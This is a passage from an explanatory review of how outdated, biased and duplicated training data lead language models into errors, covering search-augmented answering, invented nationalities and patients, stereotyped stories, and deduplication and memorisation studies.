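| *LiveNewsBench* | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
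| Hu and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |

The gains were larger on *LiveNewsBench*, which excluded questions whose answers might change. Its questions require a model to combine several articles, but they have no outdated answers that it could mistake for the right ones. When a fact has changed, the old answer is usually still online, and the model has to reject it. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and search tools also differed. Newer models may also do better on both kinds of question.

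Some correct answers given without search did not come from memory. Several models correctly named the CIA when asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, but that answer was easy to guess. On the older test FreshQA, GPT-5.2 answered 47.4 per cent of the "fast-changing" questions correctly without search, because many of the answers change slowly and predictably.

How a developer sets up the search matters as much as the model. GPT-5.2 scored 90 per cent with OpenAI's own search service and 74 per cent with the researchers' tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40 per cent with Anthropic's service, less than half its score with the researchers' tools. The companies disclose too little about these services to explain the differences. GPT-5.2 averaged 2.9 searches per question, and its score fell from 74 to 62.5 per cent when it was limited to one.

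A search engine can return outdated pages too. In *HoH* (2025), a test built around outdated information, retrieval systems returned an outdated document more than half the time. These documents lowered accuracy far more than irrelevant ones did.

Hu and colleagues found that a model may not use the right page even when a search returns it. For each wrong answer by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence, then ran the model again with only the correct documents. Most failures happened after retrieval, usually because other documents led the model to a different answer. One of their examples is the record for the most Album of the Year wins at the Grammys. A page from before February 2024 lists two sound engineers tied at four wins, which was correct then. A page from 2026 names Taylor Swift, who holds the record among artists, a narrower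 category.

The researchers then tested smaller models with fixed sets of documents. GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8 per cent of the questions when it had only the correct documents. Adding outdated ones lowered this to 64.6 per cent, or nine fewer questions. A mixture of outdated documents and pages that answered a slightly different question lowered it to 55.6 per cent. Also adding fabricated pages and old pages with new dates lowered it to 43.1 per cent, and hiding the web addresses lowered it further, to 34.0 per cent.

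Outdated documents did much less harm here than *HoH* suggests. One likely reason is that the documents had dates, so a model could do well by trusting the newest. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by a further 7.3 points. A website that republishes an old article under today's date could therefore mislead these models.

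Asking the model to judge each document before answering helped only in some cases. It raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 43.1 to 57.6 per cent when the set included fabricated pages with visible addresses, but did not help when all the misleading documents were merely outdated. It lowered the score of GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model, from 34.8 to 19.8 per cent on the fabricated pages.

A search tool can't help if the model doesn't use it, as seems to have happened with Maduro. *BlindToChange* (2026) finds that AI agents can discover changes when asked to, but often fail to look when the task only implies that something may have changed. A model has no direct sign that one of its facts is outdated, because it produces outdated facts as fluently as current ones.

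The answer keys for these tests also go out of date, so a model with newer information can be marked wrong for a correct answer. Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers in the three datasets they used and found that 86 per cent of the errors were due to later changes in the world.

### Updating the model itself

Retraining a large model from scratch whenever the world changes would cost far too much, so developers can continue training an existing one on newer text, but this can leave some old information in place. OLMo 2's pretraining ended with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, this last stage changed the year that the 7-billion-parameter version treated as current in its verb tenses from 2022 to 2024. Yet the finished model still fitted the September 2018 versions of Wikipedia articles best. The last stage seems to have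 updated the model's general placement of the present without displacing the old versions of particular articles.

Continued training can also make a model lose existing knowledge. This happened in Kaplan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, although their penalty on changed predictions prevented most of the loss.

Model editing is more selective, changing a small part of a model's parameters to replace one stored fact. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* proposes it for deprecated functions, where a developer can compile a list of changes from release notes. Few other subjects have such a list, and a fact may be stored in more than one place. Van Adrichem and colleagues edited eight models to change the year implied by verb tense. The implied year came within six years of the target, but the year the models gave when asked hardly changed. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years did no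 better, moving the implied year to the target in only one of eight models.

Adding a date to each training document addresses the surplus of old copies more directly. If every document about Ortega begins with a year before 2026 and every document about Haddad begins with 2026, a model can learn a separate answer for each year, and 900 old documents no longer outweigh 100 new ones. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, in which a marker on useful text helped small models store it, suggests that models can learn to use such labels. But many web pages have no reliable date, and the crawl date is a bad substitute because a recent crawl can contain old copies, as Cheng and colleagues found. The model would also need the current year when someone asks a question.

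Some researchers avoid mixing dates by training only on text from before a fixed day, which requires a separate model for each date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) includes three families of such models, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT-Instruct and DatedGPT, in a study of financial backtesting, or testing a trading strategy on past data. A model that had already learned how the market moved would make a strategy look better than it is, so here the researchers want the model's knowledge to be outdated.

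## Biased data: invented nationalities, patients and characters

Antoine Richard is a former French sprinter who won the national 100 metres title five times. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues replaced his name with "Naoki Tsukahara" in the opening of his Wikipedia biography, left everything else unchanged, and had a language model summarise it. The model wrote that the athlete came from Tokyo and had a Japanese father and a French mother.

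The text described him as French and didn't mention Tokyo or his parents, so the model must have taken the nationality from his name. Most people with that name probably are Japanese, so a model could learn this link from a corpus with no false statements and still be wrong about this athlete.

### Swapping the names in biographies

Ladhak and colleagues made the same kind of swap in biographies from a set covering over 9,000 people and fifteen nationalities, with 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries. They counted a hallucination when the summary gave the nationality of the name's real owner instead of the one in the text. Both summarisers, BART and PEGASUS, had learned to summarise from XSum, the BBC dataset whose reference summaries often contain unsupported details.

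| Origin of the inserted name | BART invents the nationality | PEGASUS invents it | BART guesses the country from the name alone | PEGASUS guesses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 2.83% | 0.62% | 14.3% | 12.3% |
| European | 13.08% | 1.37% | 54.5% | 18.5% |
| Asian | 27.10% | 4.57% | 71.2% | 44.0% |
| African | 3.66% | 1.60% | 35.3% | 15.7% |

"American" here includes Cuba and Brazil. The last two columns come from a separate test of the pretrained models, before they were trained to summarise. The researchers put a name into the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of ___" and checked whether each model ranked the right country first.

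PEGASUS invents far fewer nationalities because it mostly copies from the article. Its summaries reproduce an average of 8.5 consecutive tokens, compared with 2.0 for BART. When PEGASUS does invent a nationality, Asian names are again the most affected.

How often BART invented a nationality also depended on the rest of the biography. It gave people with European names an invented European nationality in 21 per cent of cases when the biography was Asian or African, compared with 6 per cent when it was American or European. The rate was 51 per cent for French names in Japanese biographies.

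The low figure for African names may be misleading because an error counts only if the summary gives the name's own nationality. If a Tanzanian name led BART to call someone Kenyan, the summary would be wrong but the error would not be counted. The recorded rate for Tanzanian names was zero in every setting, but names that several countries share could cause more errors than the table shows.

### From the name to the pretraining data

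To compare the two tests, Ladhak and colleagues ranked the fifteen countries by how well a model guessed them from names, and again by how often it invented them in summaries. Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a country's two ranks and $n$ is the number of countries. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. PEGASUS scored 0.81, which means that a country's two ranks typically differed by two or three places. For BART the paper gives both 0.80 and 0.83.

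Another possible explanation is that the models had memorized information about the real Naoki Tsukahara from Wikipedia. Ladhak and colleagues tested this by inserting names from outside Wikipedia. The rates were 4 per cent for German names, 2 per cent for French, 26 per cent for Chinese and 32 per cent for Vietnamese. BART was evidently responding to the kind of name and not only to particular famous people.

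When Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned BART on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, or from the New York Times, error rates fell to a few per cent at most. The same countries remained the most affected, as shown by correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 with the guessing test. These datasets are cleaner than XSum, but models trained on them also copy more, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

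The name swap shows what triggers the error, and the guessing test shows that the association was already there before fine-tuning, so XSum did not create it. That leaves pretraining as the source, but Ladhak and colleagues neither altered nor searched the pretraining corpus, and they offer three explanations for the regional differences:

- The corpus may describe Asian people in stereotyped ways.
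- Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese each belong mainly to one country or people, whereas Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania.
- The spelling of some groups' names may simply be easier to recognise.

Only the first of these explanations involves a fault in how the corpus portrays people. To test which is right, researchers would have to train the same model on corpora that differ in how strongly names are associated with nationalities.

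### Invented people in the news

Summarisers also seem to introduce gender bias mainly by inventing content. In *Investigating Gender Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) took 683 news articles and gave half the people in each male names and pronouns and the other half female ones. They then swapped the two halves, producing 13,660 articles in all. A summariser that favours men should mention a person more often when the article presents that person as male.

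None of the six summarisers did this to any great extent. But some summaries mentioned people who were not in the article at all, and those people were mostly of one gender. Steen and Markert measured how far the split was from even:

$$\text{hallucination bias} = \left|\,p - 0.5\,\right|$$

Here $p$ is the share of invented people who are men. The scores ran from 0.27 to 0.40, so between 77 and 90 per cent of the people each model invented were of one gender. They were probably men, because the news articles also mention men more often. Of the gendered words that Steen and Markert counted in the articles, 62 per cent were male in the CNN and Daily Mail test set and 74 per cent in XSum's.

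A Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters had the most lopsided score, so later training as a chatbot had not removed the imbalance. The scores measure only who the invented people were, not how often each model invented someone.

### When the text contradicts a stereotype

A model can misread a text that plainly states the answer if that answer goes against a stereotype. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* with 11,032 short texts about age, gender, disability, religion and social class. In one, a neighbour with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) has to calm down a neighbour with wavy hair, who is about to break a coffee table. The model must say who reacted violently.

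The right answer, the neighbour with wavy hair, contradicts the stereotype that people with PTSD are violent. Each text also has a version that fits the stereotype and a neutral one in which both people have the same trait. The wording is otherwise the same, so any difference in errors between the versions must come from the traits.

All seven models made the most errors when the text contradicted the stereotype, fewer in the neutral version, and the fewest when the text matched it. The stereotype seems to work as a shortcut that helps when it agrees with the text. GPT-4o mini's error rate was below 6 per cent in every version, while that of Llama 3.2, the smallest model, exceeded 20 per cent.

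For each pair of versions, the researchers counted the texts where a model was wrong only in one version, $b$, and those where it was wrong only in the other, $c$. They then calculated McNemar's statistic:

$$X = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Of 105 comparisons, 85 passed this threshold, whereas chance alone would produce about five. The clearest result came from comparing texts that contradicted a stereotype with neutral ones, where 34 of 35 comparisons were significant. Only 19 of 35 were significant between texts that fitted the stereotype and neutral ones.

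Zhang and colleagues use $X$, with a sign for direction, to measure causal strength, but $X$ isn't an effect size because it grows with the number of texts. If $b$ is 60 and $c$ is 30, $X$ is 10. With twice as many texts and the same error rates, it would be 20. GPT-4o mini's average score for contradicting texts compared with neutral ones was 46.5, among the highest of the seven models, but its error rates were so low that the stereotypes can have changed at most about 6 answers in 100.

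The effect appeared only when a model chose the person with the contrasting trait, such as the neighbour with PTSD. The stereotype did not affect whether models chose an uninvolved person, such as a friend who owns a guitar. Models were also more confident in the first kind of error, which makes it harder to detect from their probabilities. Some of that confidence may instead arise because the neighbour takes part in the scene and is a more plausible wrong answer than the friend.

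This experiment is good evidence that stereotypes cause faithfulness errors. Like the name swap, though, it cannot show where the stereotypes came from, because it changed the models' input, not their training data.

### Invented patients

Many requests leave a person's traits for the model to choose, as a medical teacher's request for practice cases might. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) used ten differently worded prompts to have GPT-4 invent 1,000 patients for each of 18 conditions, then compared the patients' race and gender with US figures.

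Of the 1,000 patients GPT-4 invented with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 966 were Black, including 810 Black women. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 greatly exaggerated the difference. For diseases that men and women get at similar rates, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it wrote mostly about men. It generally included too few Hispanic and Asian patients, except in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

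The exaggeration does not come mainly from the way the program picked words. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option. If a choice has two options and the model gives one of them probability $p$, the program picks it with probability

$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

Zack and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, at which $p$ must already be about 91 per cent for $p'$ to be 96.6 per cent. They also tried temperatures from 0 to 1, and the results hardly changed, even at 1, where $p'$ equals $p$.

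The skew must therefore lie in the model's own probabilities. Medical teaching material may favour typical patients, as Zack and colleagues suggest. Later training may also have strengthened the preferences GPT-4 learned in pretraining. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these explanations because the corpus is secret.

A similar study of heart disease, *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, found that 90 per cent of the heart failure patients GPT-4 invented were men, when the real share is about half. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o over-represented men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four, by an average of 17.

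Models that reason in writing before they answer have not done better. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 18-condition test on OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with 36,000 invented patients. They called a condition misrepresented if any group's share was more than 20 percentage points from the US figure.

| Model | Conditions with race misrepresented | Conditions with gender misrepresented | Median excess of Black patients |
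|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the phrase "more prevalent in" to link a disease to some group, but never a figure. Docking and colleagues suggest that reasoning may strengthen a stereotype by mentioning it explicitly. The sample is too small to settle this, and the GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study rather than a new run under the same conditions.

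A model's biases about demographic groups can also affect its diagnoses. Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a sexually active teenager with a sore throat and changed only the patient's race and gender. GPT-4 correctly ranked infectious mononucleosis first for every White patient, but for only 84 per cent of Black men and 64 per cent of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest of these men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. However, the review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* cites a study that found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy by race.

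### Invented characters

Recent models do very well on tests of whether they can recognise a stereotype. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7 per cent on BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when they write freely, by asking 23 models for about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one situation, such as a job interview, and left the model to make up the rest.

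Three models, two of which had also written stories, then read each story and recorded the character's traits. To find traits that go together, Le Jeune and colleagues used a ratio called lift:

$$\text{lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

If 10 per cent of all characters work in the arts but 40 per cent of non-binary characters do, the lift is 4. The researchers kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580 associations. They asked 247 people in Britain whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype and whether it was common in real life.

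About 15 per cent of the associations counted as harmful, and every model produced between 20 and 45 of them. All 23 models disproportionately put non-binary characters in the arts. Twelve disproportionately portrayed characters in business, finance or law as Jewish. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The prompt's language changed which stereotypes appeared. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. Others, such as the association of women with administrative jobs, appeared in all ten languages.

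Le Jeune and colleagues think the overlap between models probably comes from shared pretraining data and similar later training. This is plausible, because developers draw on much of the same web text, but the study did not examine any training data. It found no clear link between the amount of text in a language in training corpora and the number of harmful associations models produce in that language.

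The prompt may have encouraged some stereotyping. It asked for a story that reveals many details of the character's background in about 200 words, and familiar character types are a quick way to do that. The panel was 90 per cent White and all British, so it may have missed stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere.

### Reading other people's minds in inkblots

A model can also invent differences between groups. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed people four inkblots and eight abstract artworks. Some participants described what they saw by naming three objects, three concepts and a feeling. Others predicted what members of two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, would see. GPT-4o mini and a Llama 3.2 model did both tasks, answering the first as a member of each group.

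To measure how different the groups' answers were, the researchers had a model guess the group from the words alone. A score of 50 per cent means that it could do no better than a coin toss. These are the results with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Groups | People's own readings | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini's own readings | GPT-4o mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49.3% | 65.0% | 50.5% | 90.4% |
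| Men and women | 53.8% | 74.8% | 50.9% | 84.9% |
| Extroverts and introverts | 60.0% | 77.1% | 77.3% | 99.9% |
| City and country people | 50.8% | 74.9% | 55.6% | 95.4% |
| Morning and night people | 51.9% | 78.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

What people saw in the images depended very little on their group. People predicted moderate differences between groups, while GPT-4o mini predicted stark ones. Zhao and colleagues call the model's predictions "stereotype hallucination" because their content also had little to do with what people or the model had seen in the images. People's predictions were closer in meaning to the real answers.

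The contrast with people is real, but less sharp than the two labels imply. By the same measure, people also predicted differences that barely exist, partly because the researchers had falsely told them that research had found such differences. The gap between the model and people on men and women also shrank when Llama was the judge, with 71.0 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 63.8 per cent for people.

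The abstract says that models kept hallucinating stereotypes even when "fine-tuned" on participants' responses, but the experiment it describes involved no fine-tuning. The researchers put a participant's answers for three images in the prompt and asked GPT-4o mini to predict that person's answers for a fourth. The predictions varied less than real people's answers but, like those answers, differed little between groups. The researchers did not ask the model what a whole group would see, so the test does not show whether real responses would correct its stereotypes.

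### Whether a stereotyped output is a hallucination

Survey authors disagree about whether social bias is a kind of hallucination. No single answer fits all the cases above, because the answer depends on whether there is anything to check the output against.

| What the output does | Example | What to check it against | Outputs needed to show an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts or adds to the input | a French athlete becomes Japanese | the input | one |
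| Misstates how common a trait is in a group | nine in ten heart failure patients are men | population figures | many |
| Chooses a typical detail that the prompt left open | a non-binary character is an artist | nothing | none would be enough |

Calling the athlete French is a faithfulness error under any of the usual definitions. So is making up a medical history for a real patient, which GPT-3.5 did, according to the review of medical models.

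The invented patients are harder to classify, because no single case is false. A Black woman with sarcoidosis is a perfectly realistic patient. Docking and colleagues point out that the models may be writing typical cases and not a representative sample. The two aims call for different behaviour. Suppose 60 per cent of patients with some disease are women. A writer who always makes the patient a woman will match the gender of a randomly chosen real patient 60 per cent of the time. A writer who picks women 60 per cent of the time will match only

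$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$$

of the time. The best single guess, repeated a thousand times, thus makes a very bad sample.

This defence works for sarcoidosis but not for heart failure. About half of heart failure patients are women, so there is no majority for the model to exaggerate, and the typical patient it generates is wrong. A set of cases becomes a factuality error when someone presents it as representative of the real population, for instance to train doctors or other models.

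A model can misstate how common a trait is without stereotyping. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stereotype bias, which links a trait to one group, from deviation bias, which is a departure from real population figures. When asked to invent profiles of people, GPT-4o mini made 99.8 per cent of those with men's names politically liberal, and all of those with women's names. These shares are far from the real figures but nearly the same for both groups. Command R+, by contrast, made 70 per cent of men conservative but only 18 per cent of women when the prompt stated the gender.

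The inkblot predictions are easier to call hallucinations, although each is only a guess. "Republicans would see a flag" is a claim about real people, so researchers can check it by asking them.

A character in a story is different because the user asked the model to make one up. Liu, Gangal and colleagues require testers to name the world they compare an output with, and an invented artist has no such world. If the artist were a hallucination, every other detail in the story would be one too. Such a character can still do harm. Of the 50 associations that the British panel rated most harmful, most raters considered 26 common in real life and 18 not. Accuracy and harm are therefore separate questions, and a fact-checker would miss most of the harm.

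### Reducing the errors

Balancing the training data, the obvious remedy, has the least direct evidence. Ladhak and colleagues call for changes to pretraining and cite earlier work that added examples or labelled the data by gender. They also cite a finding that some methods of removing gender bias from a model's word representations mostly hide the bias. For nationalities, it is unclear what balance would mean, because most people with Vietnamese names do have ties to Vietnam. It might help more to include many texts in which the stated nationality differs from the one the name suggests, so that a model learns to follow the text.

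Changing how a summariser learns has clearer results. An adapter is a small set of new parameters that developers train while leaving the original ones alone. Ladhak and colleagues compared this with training the whole of BART and with training only its last layer:

| Parts of BART trained on XSum | European names | Asian names | All names | Average run of copied tokens | Overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L) |
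|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.08% | 27.10% | 12.87% | 2.05 | 36.4 |
| Adapter | 8.14% | 12.76% | 6.71% | 1.72 | 35.1 |
| Last layer | 3.04% | 11.58% | 4.55% | 4.67 | 32.6 |

Training only the last layer made BART copy more and cut the errors by almost two thirds, but its summaries overlapped less with the references. The adapter halved the errors even though the model copied slightly less than before, so copying more isn't the only way to reduce them. Asian names remained the most affected under all three methods, followed by European names.

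Prompt instructions have mixed effects on bias. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common a disease is in each group, the patients it invented hardly changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it invented too many women and Black patients for every disease. In *StereoTales*, forbidding stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but encouraging diverse and inclusive characters did not. Le Jeune and colleagues did not compare the stories with population figures, so they could not tell whether the models overcorrected as GPT-4 did.

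Later training appears to work best on the kinds of question that developers test. This would explain how Claude Opus 4.6 can score almost perfectly on BBQ and still produce harmful associations in stories. Models also rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than the British panel did, and those about income, education, age and religion as less harmful. A developer who used a model to screen training examples would tend to miss the stereotypes that models underrate.

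Instead of relying on the model to reproduce real frequencies, users who need invented patients could draw each patient's race and gender at random from published figures, put them in the prompt, and have the model write only the rest. Docking and colleagues suggest telling the model to follow the real distribution or showing it the cases it has already written, but they have not tested either method.

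## Duplicated data: what repeated text does to a model

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four public corpora for repeated text. They found that a 61-word passage urging readers to "apply some or all of these design in your wedding" occurs 61,036 times in the web corpus C4. A notice about downloading wallpaper occurs 40,340 times. Cheng and colleagues also found near-copies in C4.

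Much of the repeated text came from programs that fill in templates. One set of pages uses almost identical wording to advertise flights between different pairs of cities, such as Halifax to Basel and Maui to Dubrovnik. The largest group of near-copies in C4 contains 250,933 documents. In the news corpora, many duplicates were the same article on several sites.

### Two ways of finding copies

To find identical passages, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents in a corpus into one long text and built a suffix array, the alphabetical index that Infini-gram also uses. Copies of a passage are next to each other in this index, so the program can find them in one pass by comparing each entry with the next. When two documents share a run of at least 50 tokens, the program deletes it from one of them. Lee and colleagues had checked matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no accidental ones, and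 doubled the length to be safe.

Small changes, such as the city names in the flight adverts, can break up a shared run. For these near-copies the researchers used MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap:

1. The program lists every run of five consecutive words in each document.
2. A hash function turns each run into an arbitrary number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. It does this with 9,000 different hash functions.
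3. It divides the 9,000 results into 450 groups of 20. Two documents are a possible match if they agree on all 20 numbers in at least one group.
4. It compares each possible match in full, and accepts the pair if both the overlap and a measure based on the number of edits between them exceed 0.8.
5. It links accepted pairs into clusters of near-copies.

The overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of runs the documents share divided by the number of different runs in the two together:

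$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Each run is equally likely to get the smallest number, so two documents agree on any one result with probability $s$. They agree on a whole group of 20 with probability $s^{20}$, and on at least one of the 450 groups with probability

$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

The chance that the program compares two documents is 99.5 per cent if their overlap is 0.8, 30 per cent if it is 0.7 and 1.6 per cent if it is 0.6. The program can therefore skip nearly all of the 65 million billion possible pairs among C4's 360 million documents.

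| Corpus | Documents with a near-copy | Tokens in a repeated run of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B (single sentences from news) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The last column is low for LM1B because 90 per cent of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens.

### What the trained models wrote

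Lee and colleagues trained separate 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on each deduplicated version. Each model then generated 100,000 passages without a prompt. They counted a token as memorised if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also occurs in the training data.

| Training data | Memorised tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
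| Near-copies removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated runs removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Copying was more common when the prompt was the start of a duplicated document. Given the first 32 tokens of such a document, the model trained on the original corpus closely reproduced what followed over 40 per cent of the time. The other two models also copied duplicated documents more often than unique ones. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), which examined the same three models, suggests that deduplication had missed some copies.

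Deduplication did not make the models worse overall. Their perplexity on web pages without copies in the corpus was similar to the original model's. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated runs of text lowered perplexity by almost 3 points, while chance alone produced differences of about 1 point between smaller models. The original model did better only on the 4.6 per cent of C4's test pages that had near-copies in its training data, because it had seen the text before.

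None of these figures measures truth. Lee and colleagues counted a famous quotation as memorised text in the same way as a stray advert.

### How repetition uses up a model's capacity

Repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting other text. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90 per cent of the tokens were unique and the other 10 per cent were a small sample repeated many times. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when the sample contained 100 million tokens (0.1 per cent of the total) and appeared 100 times. Its loss on new text was then close to that of a model half its size.

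Repeating a larger sample fewer times or a smaller sample more times did less harm. The most harmful number of repeats depended on model size. At 1,220 repeats, repetition did the most harm to models with 10 million to 100 million parameters, which performed like models 55% of their size, while a model with 1 billion parameters performed like one 80% of its size. At 122 repeats, it did the most harm to models with around 1 billion parameters. If this trend continued, two repeats could harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Hernandez and colleagues expect a milder effect in practice, because developers train such models on far more than 100 billion tokens.

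They explain the damage as a trade-off in the training loss. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, a 400-million-parameter model has about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has a loss of zero. Suppose that memorising the sample takes up half of the larger model's capacity. Its average loss becomes

$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

which is slightly below 2.0. Training therefore favours memorising, although it makes the model worse on nine tenths of the text. With only two repeats, the model may be unable to memorise so large a sample. With a thousand, the sample is so small that memorising it takes little capacity. The damage did peak where the loss on the repeated sample approached zero, which fits this account, but the researchers did not measure how much capacity the memorised text took up.

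Repetition did the most damage to copying from the prompt, a skill that faithful summaries need. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times. When repeats made up 3 per cent of the training tokens and occurred at the most harmful frequency, models copied only as well as models a third of their size. Their general performance fell only as much as if they had lost 15 per cent of their parameters. At the last three appearances of "Potters", one very small model trained on repeats gave the correct ending a probability below 4 per cent, compared with above 97 per cent for a model trained on unique text. A model damaged this way might put the wrong name in a summary, but the researchers measured only probabilities.

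### From repetition to hallucination

A memorised passage does no harm where it belongs, as when the wallpaper notice appears at the end of a page of wallpapers. It becomes a hallucination when a model produces it in answer to something else. Raunak and colleagues measured this directly in translation experiments. Mismatched pairs led to unrelated translations with or without repetition, but the models copied training sentences only when the same English sentences recurred. So the mismatch caused the errors, and the repetition determined what the models wrote in place of a correct translation. Copying was rarer from English to German, with 2 copies in 21 translations instead of 8.

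The variety of contexts around a repeated passage seems to matter more than the number of copies. Raunak and colleagues also had their models translate a million other English sentences into German, and used an automatic check to count likely hallucinations. The check flagged 7,280 translations from the model that had seen each repeated sentence with many different inputs, and 5,009 from the model trained on mismatched pairs without repetition. It flagged only 12 from the model that had seen 21 fixed pairs a thousand times each, so that model rarely produced the repeated sentences for other inputs. Web boilerplate resembles the first case, because the same notice follows many different pages. However, these were small translation models, and large chatbots may not respond to boilerplate in the same way.

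Memorisation can cause hallucination even without duplicates. Raunak and colleagues compared translation models trained with and without each sentence pair to find the 100 pairs memorised most. They then tried putting different common words in front of each German sentence. For 51 of the 100 pairs, at least one word made the translation almost completely different, compared with 1 of 100 other pairs. The memorised pairs included unusual text such as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", and the researchers had not selected them for repetition.

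Large language models also recite familiar text when instructed to write something else. In *Memo Trap*, a test described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a model is told to end a well-known phrase in an unusual way. In most of the model families tested, larger models did steadily worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports a partial recovery in Google's PaLM, whose score fell from 54.6 at 1 billion parameters to 31.0 at 62 billion, then rose to 40.2 at 540 billion. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that longer reasoning helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but that Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. These tests show models reciting text where they should not, but they do not relate this to how many copies of the text were in the training data.

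Repetition can also make a model assign a higher probability to a false claim. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted invented passages into the pretraining data of OLMo models, including one about the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. Each time a model was trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the invented details rose, then fell back partway until the next time. This is direct evidence for the effect on probability, but the researchers did not test whether the models would assert the claims when asked about Mars.

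Krestnikov's small models chose false solutions more often as false solutions made up more of the training data. Such experiments don't show whether the same happens in ordinary chatbots. Lamba and colleagues write that duplicates may reinforce associations that lead to hallucination, but no one seems to have varied the duplicates in a full-sized web corpus and counted the false answers.

### When repetition does little harm

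Training on a whole corpus several times is much safer than repeating a small part of it a hundred times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure the effect of repeating data in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

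They estimate how much new text the repeated text is worth:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is about 15, a value they estimated from their results.

| Passes through the corpus | Tokens processed | Equivalent in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U | 1 × U |
| 4 | 4 × U | 3.7 × U |
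| 16 | 16 × U | 10.5 × U |
| 100 | 100 × U | 16.0 × U |

This does not contradict Hernandez and colleagues, who repeated only a small sample of their data. If every document occurs four times, each claim keeps the same share of the corpus, and the model cannot easily reduce its loss by memorizing a small set of passages.

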